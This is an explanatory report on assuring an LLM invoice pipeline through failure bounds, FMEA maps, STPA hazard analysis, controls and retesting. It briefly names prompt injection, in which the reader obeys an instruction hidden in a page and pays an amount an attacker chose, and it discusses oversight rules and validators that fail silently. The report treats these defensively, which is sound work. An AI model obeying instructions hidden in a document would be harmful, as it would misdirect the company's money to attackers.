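A builder can partly deal with a changing mix of documents by calculating a separate bound for each type. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar approach in drug research, which uses the rule of three separately for different age groups and for men and women.

If $u_k$ is the upper bound for type $k$ and $p_k$ is its share of the documents in use, an upper bound for the whole mix is

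$$\sum_k p_k u_k$$

Suppose the invoice reader passes every test in the table, and each document belongs to only one type.

| Type | Clean tests | Upper bound | Share now | Share next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices | 3,000 | 0.1% | 90% | 60% |
| Credit notes | 300 | 1% | 5% | 30% |
| Foreign-currency invoices | 300 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| **All documents** | | | **0.19%** | **0.46%** |

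When the mix changes, the builder can recalculate the overall bound without running new tests. As long as the three bounds hold, no mix of these documents can have a failure rate above 1%. A random sample of 300 documents from the current mix would give the same 1% bound for that mix, but it would include only about 15 credit notes. If the reader got all 15 right, it could still fail on up to 18% of credit notes.

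For a known mix of input types, adding the bounds is more cautious than necessary, because all three rates are unlikely to be at their limits at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining results from the rule of three makes the estimate more pessimistic. But if a builder relies on each bound separately, the chance that at least one of the three is too low could be as high as 14%. Using 4.1 ÷ $n$ instead of 3 ÷ $n$ for each type reduces that maximum to 5%.

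If the builder tests no documents of a given type, the upper bound on that type's failure rate is 100%. If that type makes up 0.5% of all documents, the upper bound on the overall failure rate cannot be below 0.5%, however many other documents the builder tests. Dividing the inputs into more types makes untested types more common. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) divides the inputs of a simple classifier into 62,500 cells and weights each cell's estimated failure rate by how often inputs fall in that cell during use. A follow-up, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), has to treat cells without data separately because some of them will receive inputs later.

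The documents within a type can change too. If all 300 credit notes came from two suppliers, the 1% bound may not hold for a third. The builder could calculate a separate bound for each supplier, but with 150 tests each and no failures, those bounds would be 2%, and the third supplier would still need its own tests.

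## Building a failure-mode map and deciding what to rely on

A company will never have a failure bound for every kind of document its pipeline might receive, but it still has to decide which documents the pipeline may process alone. Engineers who build aircraft, cars and medical equipment face a similar problem. Many use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways each part of a system could fail, what each failure would cause, and what would prevent or reveal it. A failure-mode map is in effect an FMEA for a pipeline.

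### From military equipment to language models

The US military published a procedure for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949. NASA used the method in the Apollo programme, and Ford adopted it in the 1970s, after which it spread through the car industry. Hospitals use it too. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, describe it as common in radiotherapy, but slow and heavily dependent on the experience of the people doing it. They had physicists, engineers and programmers use four language models to suggest further failure modes for a radiotherapy planning system.

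Engineers designed FMEA for parts that wear out or break. A language model can misread one date and read the next correctly without being broken in this sense. Pan and colleagues therefore adapted FMEA for AI, listing typical causes, warning signs and controls for 12 kinds of failure. For brittleness, the causes include relying on superficial cues, the warning sign is a large change in output after a paraphrase or a tool fault, and the controls include format checks and a safe fallback. The list omits severities and frequencies, which depend on how a company uses the system. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes a failure mode, which is something that could happen, from a risk, which also includes its probability and consequences.

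Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used severity ratings from FMEA to sort alerts from a running system. The system processed bundles of ten synthetic audit documents, such as invoices, bank statements and purchase orders. In 220 runs, 100 of which contained a planted error, automatic monitors raised 10,453 alerts. A fixed rule sent the 243 alerts rated critical to a person and only logged the 10,210 rated marginal.

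This saved a lot of reading, but the severity ratings were poor. Of the 243 critical alerts, 220 came from hidden files that the test software had counted by mistake, while 10,057 of the marginal alerts came from a known, serious fault in which one step treated every document as an invoice. The system's faults were so basic that the planted errors made no visible difference to the alerts. The researchers had fixed most severities in advance by alert type, so a fault that spoiled every run counted as marginal. A team should rate a failure by its effect on the finished work, which for the invoice pipeline means the payment.

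### Stating the function and the envelope

The invoice pipeline should pay each supplier the right amount, in the right currency, on the right day. The company defines any other payment as a failure. Sending a normal invoice to a clerk unnecessarily wastes only a few minutes, so the company counts it separately.

The operating envelope should consist of conditions that ordinary code can check. "Clear scans" would not work, because someone would have to look at each scan. The pipeline might handle a document alone only if:

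- the file is a PDF with embedded text, not a scan
- the supplier is on an approved list
- the heading identifies the document as an invoice
- the currency matches the supplier's record
- the total is no more than €10,000.

Everything else goes to a clerk. With this default, the company doesn't have to foresee every odd document to keep it out.

The company then lists the ways in which documents vary and marks which values its tests cover. This is an invented example:

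| What varies | Well tested | Few or no tests |
|---|---|---|
| Document type | Invoice | Credit note, payment summary |
| Source | PDF from accounting software | Scan, phone photo |
| Date | Month in words, day above 12 | 03/04/2026 |
| Amount | 480.00 | 480,00; −480.00; 480.00− |
| Currency | EUR, USD | "$" alone |
| Totals on the page | One | Two or more |

### Reading outputs and writing the entries

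Next, a few people compare several hundred outputs, including correct ones, with the original pages and describe each error in a sentence. They sort the errors only afterwards, so that ready-made categories don't influence what they notice.

A practical rule is to group errors that the same control would stop. A credit note that loses its minus sign looks different on the page from one that never had a minus sign, but identifying the document type would prevent the company from paying either, so they can share an entry in the map. Swapping the day and month and misreading a smudged date both produce a wrong date, but they need different controls, so they need separate entries.

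Published lists and incident records can include failures that the sample did not contain. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) describes 15 failure modes, including incorrect use of tools and changes in behaviour between model versions. Until the company has tested for these failures, it should record their frequency as unknown.

The next table shows six entries for the invoice pipeline, with all figures invented for illustration. Severity, occurrence and detection are ranks from 1 to 10, and a high detection rank means the company is unlikely to notice the failure before it pays.

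| Failure mode and trigger | Effect | Severity | Failures per 10,000 documents (occurrence rank) | Detection | Product of ranks | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader treats a credit note as an invoice | Company pays money it should receive | 8 | 4 (3) | 9 | 216 | Check the document type and send credit notes to a clerk |
| Reader swaps day and month in an ambiguous date | Payment on the wrong day | 4 | 60 (6) | 9 | 216 | Use the date format in the supplier's record |
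| Reader returns the subtotal when a page has two totals | Underpayment | 5 | 10 (4) | 4 | 80 | Compare the total with the purchase order |
| Reader takes "$" on a Canadian invoice to mean US dollars | Overpayment | 6 | 1 (2) | 8 | 96 | Compare the currency with the supplier's record |
| Reader obeys an instruction hidden in the page | Payment of an amount chosen by an attacker | 9 | Unknown | 8 | None | Compare with the purchase order and limit the amount |
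| Model adds a sentence that the parser cannot handle | Invoice waits for a clerk | 2 | 30 (5) | 1 | 10 | Make the parser more tolerant |

### Why multiplying the ranks misleads

The product in the table is the risk priority number, which engineers have long used to decide which failures to deal with first:

$$\text{RPN} = \text{severity} \times \text{occurrence} \times \text{detection}$$

For the credit note, this is 8 × 3 × 9 = 216. For the ambiguous date, it is 4 × 6 × 9 = 216. But suppose a wrongly paid credit note costs the company €2,000 on average and a wrong date costs €15 in late fees. Per 10,000 documents, the credit notes cost 4 × €2,000 = €8,000 and the dates cost 60 × €15 = €900. The two failures have the same priority number, although the credit notes cost almost nine times as much.

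Ranks show only an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of several ranks has no clear meaning. Thirteen combinations of ranks give the same product, 216. A failure with the highest severity can score below a minor one, since 10 × 2 × 5 is 100 and 4 × 6 × 6 is 144. If a company acts only on numbers above 100, a team can avoid work by changing one rank, such as lowering detection from 5 to 4, which turns 6 × 4 × 5 = 120 into 6 × 4 × 4 = 96.

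In 2019, American and German car-industry bodies published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority". A table rates each combination of ranks as high, medium or low priority, giving most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Ranks of 9, 3 and 8 get a high priority and ranks of 8, 3 and 9 get a medium one, although both multiply to 216. The table is still coarse, and would rate both the credit note and the ambiguous date as medium. The US defence standard MIL-STD-882E, from which Boston and colleagues took their severity levels, uses a grid of severity and probability.

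A company that has measured its failure rates can multiply real quantities instead of ranks, as in the calculation of costs above. Pan and colleagues give the general form:

$$\text{risk} \approx P(\text{failure}) \times \text{average severity of a failure}$$

They also warn that an average can hide the fact that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic. One wrongly paid credit note for €500,000 would cost as much as 250 average ones. The €10,000 limit in the envelope protects against such a loss better than a more precise average would.

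### Choosing stress tests and setting a release rule

The map shows where more tests would be most useful. A severe failure whose frequency is unknown, such as obeying a hidden instruction, should be tested before a frequent but harmless one. If the company has too few real documents of some kind, it can print artificial ones with known totals or search automatically for cases that fail.

The company should write its release rule before it sees the results, since it is tempting to excuse a failure afterwards. For example, it might release a version of the pipeline only if:

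- no failure with a severity of 7 or more gets past the controls in the final tests
- the upper bound on wrong payments within the envelope is at most 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 fresh documents without a failure
- every document type in the envelope has at least 300 fresh tests of its own.

Credit notes are outside this envelope, but the company still has to test the check that keeps them out. Suppose 1% of all documents are credit notes, and the check stops all 300 new ones in a test. By the rule of three, it misses at most about 1% of credit notes, or one in 10,000 of all documents. The same bound would apply to an invoice reader that handled all 300 correctly, but the check is more likely to pass because it only has to recognise a credit note, while the reader also has to work out what to do with the amount.

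After a pipeline passes its tests, a company can still introduce it in stages. Reid and colleagues recommend staged testing, which gradually raises the limit on how much harm a system could do. The pipeline might first read invoices while clerks continue to enter them by hand, then pay only invoices under €500, and later work up to the full limit. At each stage, the company compares the new results with the map.

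### When no part has failed

FMEA considers one part at a time, so it can miss failures that arise between parts that all work. Suppose the invoice reader correctly reads an invoice for €480 on Monday, and the payment code schedules a transfer for Thursday. On Tuesday the supplier cancels the invoice with a credit note. The document-type check sends the credit note to a clerk, who has until Friday to process it. On Thursday the company pays €480 that it no longer owes. Every part worked as designed, and the delay in processing the credit note came from the control that the map prescribed for credit notes.

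System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for problems like this. Nancy Leveson developed it from a theory which, as *RL-STPA* (2026) explains, treats accidents as the result of inadequate control and not as chains of broken parts. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. The team lists the losses it wants to avoid, such as paying money the company does not owe, and the hazards that can lead to them.
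2. It draws the control structure. This shows who or what gives commands, what they control, and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a program or a language model.
3. For each command, it asks how that command could become unsafe.
4. It works out what could cause each unsafe command.

The third stage uses a fixed set of questions. The table applies them to the command by which the payment code releases a transfer.

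| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The code does not give it | A valid invoice stays in the clerk's queue until after its due date |
| The code gives it when it should not | The code pays a credit note |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The code pays an invoice before the clerk opens the credit note that cancels it |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | A monthly payment continues after the contract ends |

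The team rewrites each hazard as a rule that forbids it. In this example, the code must not pay an invoice while another document from the same supplier is waiting for a clerk.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) work best together. STPA is a worst-case analysis, so it produces no failure rates and cannot be used to tell which of two hazards is more common. FMEA covers each component in more detail, and its entries can include measured frequencies.

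Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to AI. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to a tool that, much like the invoice pipeline, has a language model, validators, a voting step, a gate that controls the export of reports, and an engineer on call. The hazards it found include an unlogged call to the model, a set of rules that changes between runs, and a report emailed while validation errors remain unresolved. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a rule that safeguards must always match or exceed the actual capabilities of the deployed model. A company would break this rule if it let its invoice reader send emails but still checked only payments.

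### Controls and their weaknesses

Input checks are usually the easiest control to add. Before the model runs, ordinary code can look up the supplier, reject scans and search for the words "credit note". These checks work the same way every time, but they miss cases their author did not anticipate. For example, a search for "credit note" would let through a German credit note headed "Gutschrift".

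Validators, which check the model's output, are most useful when they compare it with information that did not come from the model, such as a purchase order. A validator can stop working without anyone noticing. In Boston and colleagues' system, the step that should have compared documents with each other received none and reported a pass every time. A company can guard against this by regularly putting known errors, such as ten wrong totals, through the pipeline. If the validator catches none of them, part of the pipeline is disconnected.

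A component that abstains returns no answer and passes the document to a person. Pan and colleagues count this as a success when the system lacks the information it needs. Knowing when to abstain is harder, because a model's confidence is often a poor guide. A fixed rule is easier to test. For example, the component could abstain whenever a date has two valid readings and the supplier's record does not settle which is right. If this affects 200 documents in 10,000 and a clerk spends two minutes on each, the work takes less than seven hours. At €30 an hour, that costs about €200, compared with the €900 in late fees that wrong dates cause in the example.

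Human review has its own failure modes. People who see hundreds of correct totals may start approving them without looking, a tendency known as automation bias. The company could have the clerk enter the total before seeing the model's answer, and could plant errors to measure how many the clerk catches. It also has to limit how many documents it refers, since a clerk who checks 300 a day has less than two minutes for each.

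Sometimes the best control is to limit the kinds of input the system handles. If the company cannot get enough credit notes to test the reader, it can leave credit notes to clerks indefinitely and still automate most of its invoices. It can add a document type later, once it has evidence that the reader handles that type well. For agents with more freedom, Pan and colleagues recommend starting with tasks that a person confirms, and requiring separate approval for irreversible actions until the controls have worked in real use.

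### What should trigger a retest

Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. For the invoice pipeline, this could mean:

| Change | Why the old evidence may not apply | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | It may misread documents that the old one read correctly | All earlier tests, plus a new search for failures |
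| New prompt or settings | These affect every document | All earlier tests |
| New parser, tool or software for running the model | Later steps may receive different data | The changed step and every step after it |
| New supplier or source of documents | Layouts and date formats may be unfamiliar | A sample from the new source, with a clerk handling the rest until it passes |
| Different mix of familiar documents | The overall failure rate may change | Recalculate the bound and add tests for types that have become common |

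This only works if the company knows which version produced each result. One hazard in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* is that two outputs from the same analysis are labelled with different model versions and nobody notices. The pipeline should therefore record the model, prompt and parser versions with every payment.

A supplier may also change a model without announcing it. To detect this, a company can run the same set of documents with known answers every day. Pan and colleagues call these documents sentinel cases. If an update breaks 5% of documents, a random sample of 60 sentinel cases has about a 95% chance of including at least one that fails. A change that affects one document in 1,000 would probably go unnoticed, so sentinel cases cannot replace a full retest.

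### NIST's testing guidance

NIST's current guidance covers how to organise an evaluation and leaves the choice of tests to the company. In August 2026, NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) and accepted comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, summarises the framework's four stages: an organisation states its objectives, designs the evaluation, carries out the measurements, and then questions what the results mean.

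For the invoice pipeline, the goal might be to find out whether the company can stop checking invoices under €10,000 by hand. That goal determines which tests matter, and a high score on a public benchmark would do little to meet it.

Marks, a risk consultant, points to the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. If managers reward a team for sending fewer than 5% of invoices to clerks, the team may widen the envelope to meet that target. Marks recommends asking what an evaluation did not test before relying on it.

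Other NIST documents cover parts of the same problem. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents NIST's draft AI 800-2, which gives preliminary advice on automated tests of language models and agents. NIST invited comments on the draft until the end of March 2026. In its outline for a possible international standard on AI testing, NIST proposes a general framework without detailed methods, because the methods are changing so quickly.

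Guidance on monitoring systems after release is less developed. For its report AI 800-4, NIST (2026) held three workshops and reviewed the literature, and found repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. The report mainly lists unsolved problems, so companies cannot use it as instructions.

### Whether the analysis reduces failures

No controlled trials appear to have compared AI pipelines built with and without a failure-mode map. Such a trial would be expensive because researchers would have to check about 23,500 invoices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong payments from 0.2% to 0.1%. They would also need many separate pipelines, because otherwise a single good team could explain the result.

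The most encouraging case study is Google's trial of STPA on the reliability of one of its services. Mylius reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and that doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That would be a good result for modest effort, but the estimate is Google's own, made with hindsight, and it does not show how many of the defects the engineers would have found by other means.

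There is better evidence for some individual controls. The one-paragraph warning that sharply reduced silent failures in ArrivalBench worked much like an entry in a failure-mode map, because it named a trigger in advance. A team making its own map might not have thought of that trigger. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how much the controls they recommend for agents improve reliability in real use.

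A company can at least measure its own progress if it records how much it uses the pipeline. Pan and colleagues measured progress this way for self-driving cars in California. They counted 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when a test car left autonomous mode, and divided each month's count by the miles driven. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%, while Waymo's apparent fall of 2% could have been chance. A car can leave autonomous mode without having an accident, and changes in routes or vehicles could have affected the figures. An invoice company could similarly calculate wrong payments per 10,000 invoices before and after it adds a control. The comparison would be more convincing if the company left a randomly chosen half of the invoices without the new control for a few weeks and had clerks check that half.

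### Too many inputs, old maps and false assurance

One objection is that no map can cover every possible input. The six features in the table of document variations already have 648 combinations, and 300 tests of each would take 194,400 documents. Testing every pair of values takes far fewer documents, because each one covers 15 pairs, and fewer than 20 well-chosen documents can include them all. This would reveal a failure that always occurs when a scan has two totals, but it might miss one that occurs only when the scan also uses a comma as the decimal mark.

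The envelope reduces the problem further, because the company has to test only the combinations the envelope allows. But it cannot prevent failures that depend on something nobody thought to list. A reader that gets one particular amount wrong, as gpt-oss-20b did with 2/7 of 84, could fail on an invoice that meets every condition. The company therefore still needs to check paid invoices at random and limit how much one mistake can cost.

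The objection that maps go out of date is also justified, since models, suppliers and attackers all change. In security, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it says supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. A non-malicious change of invoice layout is a different problem, but it also calls for regular updates. Each entry in the map should list the date of its last test and the versions tested. If an entry is too old, or a retest is due, the documents it covers go back to a clerk.

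A neat table can also give managers more confidence than the tests justify, especially if it has a number in every box. Leaving "unknown" in the frequency column helps. The company can also estimate how much the map is missing, using a method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. It sorts the failures found in random checks into modes and counts the modes that occurred exactly once:

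$$P(\text{next failure is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{\text{number of modes seen once}}{\text{number of failures}}$$

If 40 wrong payments include six failure modes that occurred only once, about 15% of future failures will probably be of kinds that the checks have not yet found. The estimate is rough with so few failures, and it assumes that the documents stay much the same. A company in this position has good reason to keep the payment limit, even if every failure mode on its map has a control.
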